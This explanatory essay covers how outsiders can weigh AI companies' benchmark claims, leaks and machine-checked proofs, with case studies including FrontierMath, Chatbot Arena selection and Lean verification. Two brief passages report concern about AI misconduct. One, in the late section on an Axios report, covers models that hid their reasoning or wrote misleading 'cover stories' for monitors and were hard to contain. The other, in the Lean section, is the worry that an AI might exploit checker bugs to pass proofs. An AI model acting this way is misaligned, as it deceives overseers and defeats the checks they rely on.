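Companies also publish bad news that these models predict they would hide. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the model did much worse than its predecessor on a test of finding details in long texts. Anthropic said it had kept the test for scientific honesty but was phasing it out because it didn't resemble normal use. Smith suggests that companies may disclose bad news to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Anthropic's criticism of the test may be fair, but it would have been more convincing if the company had published it before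 the model did badly.

### People are too generous to silence

All these models assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this assumption in a laboratory game (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more the closer the guess was, and the first player earned more the higher it was.

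If everyone were perfectly rational, all first players with a number above 1 would report it. In the experiment, first players reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much the first players withheld depended closely on what they expected the guessers to do. Those expectations were accurate on average, so the first players were taking advantage of a mistake that guessers really made.

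The guessers weren't suspicious enough when they didn't get repeated feedback. Readers of AI news are usually in the same position, since they rarely find out what a company left unpublished. They should probably be more suspicious of a missing benchmark score than they naturally would be.

### The best of many

A company can also mislead people with accurate numbers if it publishes only the best of them. Any measured score is partly luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants of a model, and luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level.

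| Variants tested | Average amount by which the best score exceeds the true level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations |
| 27 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 50 | 2.25 standard deviations |

Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). On this popular leaderboard, people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues collected samples of the votes from January to March 2025 and traced anonymous models to their developers. They found 10 private variants from Google and none from academic laboratories. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

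The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names to see how much a second attempt could help. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, since each margin was about 20 points either way, but it doesn't answer the objection, because picking the highest score exploits this kind of random variation.

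LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' summary gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the table, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes. With the same standard deviation, Meta would have gained about 10 points from luck by testing 27 variants.

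This advantage fades after release because a variant that was lucky in earlier votes is no more likely to be lucky in new ones. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and 3,000 from after it, luck in the first batch counts for only half as much in the combined score. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. That helps, though a company gets most of its publicity in the first few days.

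If the variants really differ in quality, testing them also helps a company find a better model, and LMArena reasonably counts this as a benefit. Users get that benefit only if the company releases the variant that won. Meta's prominent leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released for download.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues wrote that only a few favoured companies could test many variants privately. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test privately if there was capacity, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, and they say they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in relatively few votes. LMArena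 had its own reputation to protect. It didn't dispute the count of 27, which matters more than either side's motives.

Selection can also happen within a single result. Suppose a new model beats an old one by 10 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of two others. Its average is about 2.7 points higher, although it is worse at two of the three tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined comparisons between leading models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half, the model with the better average failed at least one of three lenient tests: whether its lead was large compared with the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether it would still lead if a few favourable tasks were removed.

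### The FrontierMath affair

A dispute over a selected result began in November 2024, when Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished so that developers couldn't train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2%. The previous best was 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

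The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved. In January a contractor complained about this on LessWrong in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

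Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the questions and solutions for most of them. Epoch AI was still preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had independently tested the model.

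Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). OpenAI denied using the benchmark problems to guide the development of o3. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems might not be enough, because a developer that repeatedly tests early versions of a model on them and keeps whichever scores best gains an advantage without training on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders had no way to check.

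Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%, roughly 15 points lower than in OpenAI's test. The gap is too large to be due to chance. With 180 problems in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch AI's, it is about four times the standard error.

Several innocent explanations are possible, and more than one may be right. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, given it more computing time, or tested it on a different selection of problems. Epoch AI hadn't run OpenAI's tests, so it could only suggest these reasons.

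Results on the ARC-AGI puzzles support the explanation that the model itself had changed. The foundation behind the puzzles also found that the released o3 did much worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

The gap between the two scores therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. A better test would compare one model's scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on the 50 whose solutions it lacked, provided the two sets were equally hard. Even then, with only 50 problems in the second set, the test could detect only a large advantage.

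Readers in December had good reason to believe that some version of o3, with some amount of computing, had scored 25%, but not to expect that score from the model they would be able to use. Released models did soon pass 25%, though. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 38% when Epoch AI tested it.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the original problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher on the corrected version but ranked in much the same order. Both of o3's original scores probably understated its mathematical ability, but the comparison between models was still fairly reliable.

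### "Four times as productive"

Companies also publish results from surveys of their own staff. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that preceded Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that technical employees estimated AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic said it took the estimate seriously and that the figure matched its experience of the model. But the company didn't at first publish the full survey results or explain exactly what it meant by productivity.

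The size of a reported gain depends heavily on how the gain is defined. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make 20 charts in an hour, and each would take 12 minutes by hand. Making all 20 by hand would take four hours, so the engineer could honestly report a fourfold gain. But if only three of the charts were useful, the engineer could have made those by hand in 36 minutes.

Speeding up some tasks also speeds up a whole job by less than people may expect. If an employee spends half the day writing code and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the day's work takes 55% as long as before, so the employee works about 1.8 times as fast overall. The company as a whole may gain less if everyone is waiting for the same experiments to finish.

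One outside researcher, who had also talked to Anthropic employees, guessed that AI helped about as much as having staff work 1.55 times as fast. The researcher estimated that a true fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic thought a doubling would require roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Without knowing what the survey measured, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was close to its own threshold or far below it.

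Anthropic had published more about a survey for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Sixteen people reported gains of between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If only one person answered 700%, leaving out that answer would lower the mean to about 115%. Readers can calculate this only because Anthropic published the number of people and the range along with the mean.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. Developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them about 20%, but they took longer when they could use it. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up work by perhaps 15% to 20% overall, which was much more cautious than his staff's estimates.

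The survey still provides some evidence. Employees' estimates rose from about 2.5 times with Opus 4.6 to 4 times with Mythos Preview. If similar respondents answered the same questions and exaggerated to a similar degree each time, the rise suggests that the newer model helped more, even if neither figure is right. Anthropic published more details of the Mythos survey in the system card for Opus 4.7, after outsiders had criticised their omission.

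### The trials that drug companies didn't publish

Medicine shows how misleading selective publication can be, and how outsiders can measure it. Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials they run to get a drug approved, including those they never publish. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in medical journals.

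The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as unfavourable. In the journals, 94% of trials appeared to have succeeded, but the true figure was 51%. The published results made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

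In this case, companies left 61% of the unfavourable trials unpublished but under 3% of the positive ones, so failure to publish a trial was strong evidence that its result was disappointing, with a likelihood ratio of about 23. A publication that presented a trial as positive was much weaker evidence that the result was truly positive, with a likelihood ratio of about 3, because companies had also presented many disappointing trials that way.

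Readers can't apply the ratio of 23 to AI. A drug company has a patent, so publishing a successful trial usually does it little harm, whereas an AI company may give away its best method by publishing. Turner and colleagues could also count the unpublished trials because the FDA had a list of them. Nobody keeps such a list for AI, so outsiders often don't know how many tests a company ran.

### What developers should report

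Developers could supply much of the missing information. They should say how many models, versions and settings they tried, and how they chose the one they reported. Readers need that count to correct for selection. If they know that a score is the best of 27 and how much scores vary by chance, they can subtract roughly two standard deviations. Similarly, readers can better judge a collection of successes, such as the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026, if they know how many problems the model attempted.

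Companies should describe their test settings in enough detail for somebody to repeat the test or at least explain a different result. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to identify the exact version of the model, describe the elicitation and any active safeguards, and report the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score, and results under alternative conditions. If OpenAI had published all this for o3 in December 2024, Epoch AI wouldn't have had to guess the following April why its own score was lower. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body should see any details that are too dangerous to publish, and release a public statement about them.

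Developers should also report failures, including tests they abandoned and versions that scored worse. The most reliable way to ensure this is to commit, before anyone knows the result, to publishing it. When xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI kept the right to publish whatever it found, and reported that the model scored 2% on the hardest set of FrontierMath problems.

A company that fixes its criteria in advance cannot choose its measure of success after seeing the results. Before a test, the company could give an outside body a dated document stating which model it will test, which score it will treat as the main result, and what result would change its mind. The outside body could keep the document confidential until the results come out, to protect the company's plans.

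Publishing the number of attempts would do a company very little harm, since a rival can't build a better model by learning that somebody tested 27 variants. By Verrecchia's reasoning, readers should be more suspicious of a company that hides this number than of one that hides its training method.

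## How to weigh leaks

A leak can reveal test results that a company would have kept private, because companies can't fully control what employees tell reporters or what somebody leaves on an unprotected server. Leaks still aren't a fair sample of what the company knows, because sources and reporters select what they think is worth sharing.

Suppose a company has 100 private results, of which ten are striking successes, ten are striking failures and 80 are unremarkable. If employees leak 20% of the striking results and 1% of the others, striking results make up about 83% of what reporters hear. If reporters then publish half of the striking results they hear about and a tenth of the others, striking results make up about 96% of what they publish. Someone who followed the company only through leaks would think almost every result was a striking success or a striking failure.

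### Documents, people and rumours

Documents are usually the easiest leaks to check, because a reporter can ask experts where the file came from and ask the company whether it is real. But an authentic document can still be wrong. A log of test results deserves more trust than a memo asking for a bigger budget, because the memo's author was trying to persuade someone.

Outsiders can sometimes check leaked material directly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the company had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. Programmers could then read how the tool worked without trusting anyone's description, but they couldn't learn from the code how capable Anthropic's next model would be.

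A former employee who speaks under their own name has a reputation to lose, and readers can look up what job the person did and when. The dates matter because inside knowledge soon becomes outdated. In November 2024, according to TIME, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that the gains from bigger models had plateaued. Sutskever knew far more about large training runs than most commentators, but he had left OpenAI in May and probably knew about its autumn tests only second-hand. His start-up also stood to gain if bigger models mattered less.

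Readers have to rely on the reporter to judge what an anonymous source could see and why they spoke. Employees who talk to reporters may lose their jobs, so anonymity isn't a sign of dishonesty. But "a person familiar with the matter" could be the engineer who ran a test or someone who heard about it from a colleague. A good report says which, and whether the reporter saw any documents. It also gives details that could later be shown to be wrong, such as a score or a release date. Two sources who attended the same presentation can confirm that it took place, but they can't independently confirm that its results were correct.

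A rumour has no source that anyone can question. In January 2025, several accounts on X hinted at a historic breakthrough at OpenAI. Their owners acted like insiders but gave no good evidence that they were, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the hype was "out of control again". Anyone could have started such a rumour whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It may be a useful tip for a reporter, but it should hardly change readers' minds.

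### Q* and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back a few days later. Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) then reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal. Two unnamed people told them that the letter warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of the two said that a new model from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources, and that some colleagues thought it might be a breakthrough towards AGI.

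The reporters said they hadn't seen the letter, hadn't received a response from its writers, and couldn't verify what the model could do. Their sources didn't specify the safety concerns in the letter.

The most specific claim was that the model did mathematics at the level of grade-school students. That wasn't impressive by itself, because OpenAI had reported eight months earlier that GPT-4 correctly answered 92% of a standard set of grade-school problems. Something else presumably excited the researchers, perhaps how the model had learned or how quickly it was improving, but the report didn't include this.

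Some readers guessed from the name that OpenAI had combined Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning, with A*, an algorithm for finding routes. An unsigned letter circulated online claiming that an OpenAI system had broken a standard form of encryption, but nobody authenticated it. Hetzner (2023) wrote in Fortune that a potential breakthrough may have contributed to Altman's removal. Tong and colleagues' sources had made a similar claim, but had listed the letter to the board as only one of several grievances.

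The number of outlets carrying the story made it look better confirmed than it was. Hetzner cited the Reuters report, and The Japan Times (2023) printed a version of it, so all three articles depended on the same two people. In the Japan Times version, one of the two said that OpenAI had acknowledged Q* and the letter in an internal message after reporters contacted the company. A spokesperson replied that the message, from the executive Mira Murati, had only alerted staff to certain media stories and had not commented on their accuracy. If the spokesperson was right, the message doesn't confirm the story, because Murati was only passing on what the reporters had. The Verge reported that a person familiar with the matter said the board never received such a letter.

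The claim that Q* existed has held up well. A week later Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" in an interview, but didn't explain what Q* was. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, formerly called Q*. This time its reporters had seen an internal document as well as talking to unnamed people. That September OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which news outlets identified as the product of Strawberry. The 2023 report had therefore given the public a glimpse of an important line of research about ten months before the model's release.

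Later evidence gives much less support to the link with Altman's dismissal. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that the board had lost trust in Altman, and that its decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't examine the underlying evidence, but the summary is still better evidence than two anonymous people's account of a letter that no reporter had seen. Nothing has emerged to show that the 2023 model was itself a threat to humanity. Reasoning models did become far more capable, but someone could have worried about where the research would lead without having seen a dangerous system.

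### The slowdown reports of 2024

A year later, the leaks described disappointing results. According to TIME, The Information reported doubts at OpenAI after an unreleased model called Orion failed to meet expectations in internal tests. Reuters and Bloomberg then suggested that several leading companies were getting diminishing returns from larger models.

Gary Marcus told TIME that AI had "hit a wall" and that "now it seems like we are stuck". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company hadn't seen "any signs of deviations from scaling laws", and OpenAI declined to comment. When Marcus posted that his predictions had been right, Altman replied that "there is no wall".

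A report that a model fell short of expectations is hard to interpret without knowing what people had expected. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic and came away thinking that their expectations had been extremely high. Some had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then. A model could improve greatly on its predecessor and still disappoint them.

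The loss figures that Pachocki published two years later allow a partial check of the reports. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. So the reports were largely right that OpenAI was having trouble with pretraining. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the company had no obvious reason to invent two years of little progress in pretraining.

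Orion is an awkward case because it is the one clear exception to the flat trend. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and its loss was lower than GPT-4o's, so the model that had disappointed people was better at prediction than the models before it. People may have been disappointed by its abilities or by its cost, and OpenAI's next major model fits the second explanation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5 because it was concentrating on the stages after pretraining, known as post-training, with a smaller model. OpenAI evidently thought this was a better use of money than another very large pretraining run.

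That decision also makes the flat curve harder to interpret. A company that stops trying to build larger base models will show little progress in pretraining even if larger ones would have worked. The failure to scale up that gw describes may be due as much to trouble carrying out large runs as to any limit on what those runs could achieve. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Raschka uses the complete chart to support his view that pretraining is not plateauing. Someone who looked only at the years before 2026 could reasonably have concluded that it was.

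Marcus's inference that AI was stuck failed much sooner, when OpenAI announced o3, with its large gains from reinforcement learning, in December 2024, about a month after the reports. Other people had drawn a more careful conclusion from the same leaks. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told TIME that scaling alone might not be enough, since each large increase in scale required different innovations, but that this didn't mean AI progress would slow overall.

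The denials were weak evidence against the reports, since companies that depended on investors' faith in scaling would probably have issued them whether or not the reports were true. The denials may still have been true. Altman's statement was too vague to test, but he had probably seen early results from o3, and progress did continue. Anthropic's statement was about scaling laws, and a model can have the loss a scaling law predicts and still not be worth what it cost.

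OpenAI's figures can't show whether the reports were right about other companies. The curve Kaplan published suggests Anthropic's pretraining was still improving before 2026. At the end of November 2026, Mowshowitz was still urging Google to publish its figures.

### The Mythos draft

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could retrieve them, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Its blog software made uploaded files public unless somebody changed a setting. The files included a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described as "by far the most powerful AI model" it had developed.

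Nolan could check this leak unusually well. Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had separately found and reviewed the documents. Anthropic then confirmed on the record that it was testing a new model with a few customers. It blamed human error for the exposure, so no leaker's motive had shaped what came out.

But the draft was still an advertisement, written for the public even though Anthropic lost control of when people would read it. The claim of "dramatically higher scores" than those of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, therefore deserved about as much trust as it would have in a finished announcement. Anthropic also wrote that the model was "far ahead of any other AI model" in cybersecurity, although it couldn't have tested its rivals' unreleased models.

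Drafts can also change. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the files included two versions of the post that differed only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Anyone who reported "Capybara" as the name of the coming product would have been wrong despite quoting an authentic document.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to it, as planned in the draft. The model scored about 161 on the company's capability index, compared with about 153 for Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken Anthropic roughly six months. The announcement confirmed the name, the cautious release and a large improvement, though the scores still came from Anthropic itself.

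Some readers went further and wondered whether AI progress had permanently sped up. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the older trend. METR estimated in November that the pace had doubled, so the people who expected a lasting acceleration may have been right, but they could not have known that from a draft about one model.

Others tried to work out how Anthropic had trained the model. In the draft, Anthropic had described Mythos as larger than its Opus models. One outside researcher guessed from the company's total supply of computing power that the training had taken about 10^27 operations, a figure that wasn't in the leak. That is over ten times the limit that Sam McCandlish later gave for most Claude models of 2026, in the statement that 机器之心 reported. He didn't name Mythos, so the guess may still be right.

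### "Too powerful to ever release"

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published a much broader claim. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said unreleased models had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

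The sources gave as their reasons that models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills also pointed to public evidence of what unreleased models could do, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Responding on the record, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

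Mills didn't name the models or give any test results, so readers can't tell whether a model escaped its restrictions once in 10,000 attempts or most of the time. They also can't tell how many of the sources had worked with the models and how many had only heard colleagues argue about them. The one researcher Mills quoted at length was predicting what would happen if developers made models "much smarter".

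Two dozen sources is a large number for a news story, but it doesn't show how widespread the fear is. Suppose the two companies employ 10,000 people between them and only 5% think the models are too dangerous to release. Those 500 people could easily supply two dozen sources, and they would be the most likely to talk. Some of the sources also had a reason to speak publicly, because they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. This motive doesn't make them wrong, and people who risk their jobs to give a warning probably believe it.

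The Axios headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which went further than its sources, since some of the insiders thought the control problems were fixable. On the same day, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) retold the Axios report in still stronger language. It had no separate evidence, so reading both articles gave no more reason to believe the claim than reading one.

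The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published support one narrow part of the report, that both companies had unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. Both companies' curves end with such models, but neither company's figures show whether it can control them.

Readers therefore have good reason to believe that the models exist and that some people close to them are seriously worried. The claim that no safeguard will ever work requires much more evidence. Employees may have seen every existing safeguard fail, but they can't have tested those that haven't been invented yet. This is a claim about all future methods, like the sceptic's claim that language models will never do X.

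### How often leaks are right

In all four cases, the claims about a particular project or model held up better than the conclusions people drew from them. This makes sense, because an employee who sees a test result can't see from it how the whole field will develop. A reader who learns that one model disappointed its developers still needs to know what else they are working on before predicting next year's progress.

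The four cases can't show how reliable leaks are in general. They became famous partly because they involved important companies and something came of them, while most people have forgotten the leaks that led nowhere. Even if four leaks picked at random had all proved right, the true success rate could be as low as 47%, since at that rate all four would still be right about 5% of the time.

It is also unclear what to count, because one report can make several claims. The Q* report was right that the project existed, but sources disagreed about whether the board received a letter, and the letter probably wasn't why the board fired Altman. A scorer who treats the report as one item could mark it right or wrong, depending on which claim they care about.

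Researchers could better estimate how often leaks are accurate by starting with every leak about AI models that a few chosen outlets published in, say, 2024. They would divide each report into separate claims before looking up what happened, then score the claims that later evidence could settle. They would have to leave many unscored, because companies never released the model or the test results. The claims they could score might also be unusually accurate, since companies are more likely to release models that work.

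## Results anyone can check from models nobody outside can use

Outsiders have to trust whoever leaked a test score, but they can check some of a private model's outputs themselves. If someone says that 1,022,117 is 1,009 times 1,013, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a secret model or a lucky guess. Nobody knows a practical way to factorize the hardest numbers of several hundred digits on ordinary computers, but checking the factors takes a fraction of a second. If a company published the factors of such a number, and somebody else had chosen the number, outsiders would know at once that the company had found something remarkable.

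Programs are harder to check. A program that works on 1,000 test inputs may still crash on the next one, but a proof can cover every input. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a data-compression library, and then proved the new code correct for every possible input.

### What Lean checks

The AI wrote that proof in Lean, a programming language created by de Moura for stating and proving theorems. Mathematicians usually skip steps that an expert can fill in, but in Lean each step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any fails.

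The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone defined "prime" so that no number qualified, every statement about all primes would be true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

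People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. This can be quick if the definitions come from Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, which experts have checked. But in November 2026 a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Readers also need to compare the Lean theorem with the announcement. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the Lean proof covers one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the company's papers also say infinitely many exist. Readers have to rely on the papers for that claim.

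The kernel itself may have bugs. Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found several that year, when AI had become very good at looking for them. Some worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. Mathematicians can reduce the risk by running the same proof through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness.

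Even when anyone is free to check a result, doing so sometimes requires a large computer. The Xena post reports that its author's machine ran out of memory when Anthropic asked him to look at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Olympiad medals and old solutions

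A proof in ordinary language needs a human judge. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and each requires a proof several pages long, according to Scientific American. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its answers.

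Official grading is better evidence, but any good mathematician could check the marks because both companies published their models' solutions. Outsiders could not check how the companies had prepared the models. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google said it had given its model high-quality solutions to earlier problems and general hints about Olympiad questions, but nobody outside could measure how much this helped.

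A correct solution may also be old. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the company's model had solved ten open problems from the list the mathematician Paul Erdős left. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print, and the executive deleted the post, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). Lean could not have caught this mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new. The model had done a useful literature search, which is a different ability from solving open problems.

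Novelty is easier to establish for a famous problem because many experts would have noticed an earlier solution. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom was one of the mathematicians who verified the disproof.

Another way to ensure novelty is to use unpublished problems. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten from their own research as a challenge called First Proof. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, Pachocki at first thought an internal OpenAI model had solved six, then lowered the count to at least five. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Even a company with full access to its model can misjudge a proof that no software has checked.

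### What the October 2026 release established

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three that had none, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Within days it had repaired 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider these repairs normal for research at this level (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

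Even when a paper comes with Lean code, software may not have checked its main result. Xena points out that of 290 theorems released with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more.

The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 it solved or advanced were about 9% of the total. OpenAI counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems tried. The failures don't make any of the proofs less sound, whereas a company that tests 27 variants of a model and publishes only the best score exaggerates the model's ability.

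The failures do matter for predicting what the model will do next. A mathematician with a new problem might give the model a 9% chance of making progress on it, but only if the problem resembles the ones OpenAI chose. If the company picked problems that looked easy for AI, the chance for a new problem would be lower. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The rate evidently depends heavily on which problems are in the sample, what counts as success, or both.

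A week before the release, an independent advisory group of mathematicians asked companies to disclose this kind of information. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that they say how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. It also asks for the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the cost for every result. OpenAI published statistics on the problems it had tried, but provided prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results.

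*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Steve Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That suggests people helped very little with those proofs, though outsiders can't confirm it without the full records. At least one of the most impressive results was an exception. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI said this proof didn't come from its standard procedure, so one short prompt may not have been enough.

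The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem solved or advanced. That is cheap for research mathematics, though it leaves out the cost of training the model and any work by OpenAI's staff.

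### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Outsiders could trust it more easily than many of the October papers because its Lean code proved the full conjecture. The day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof.

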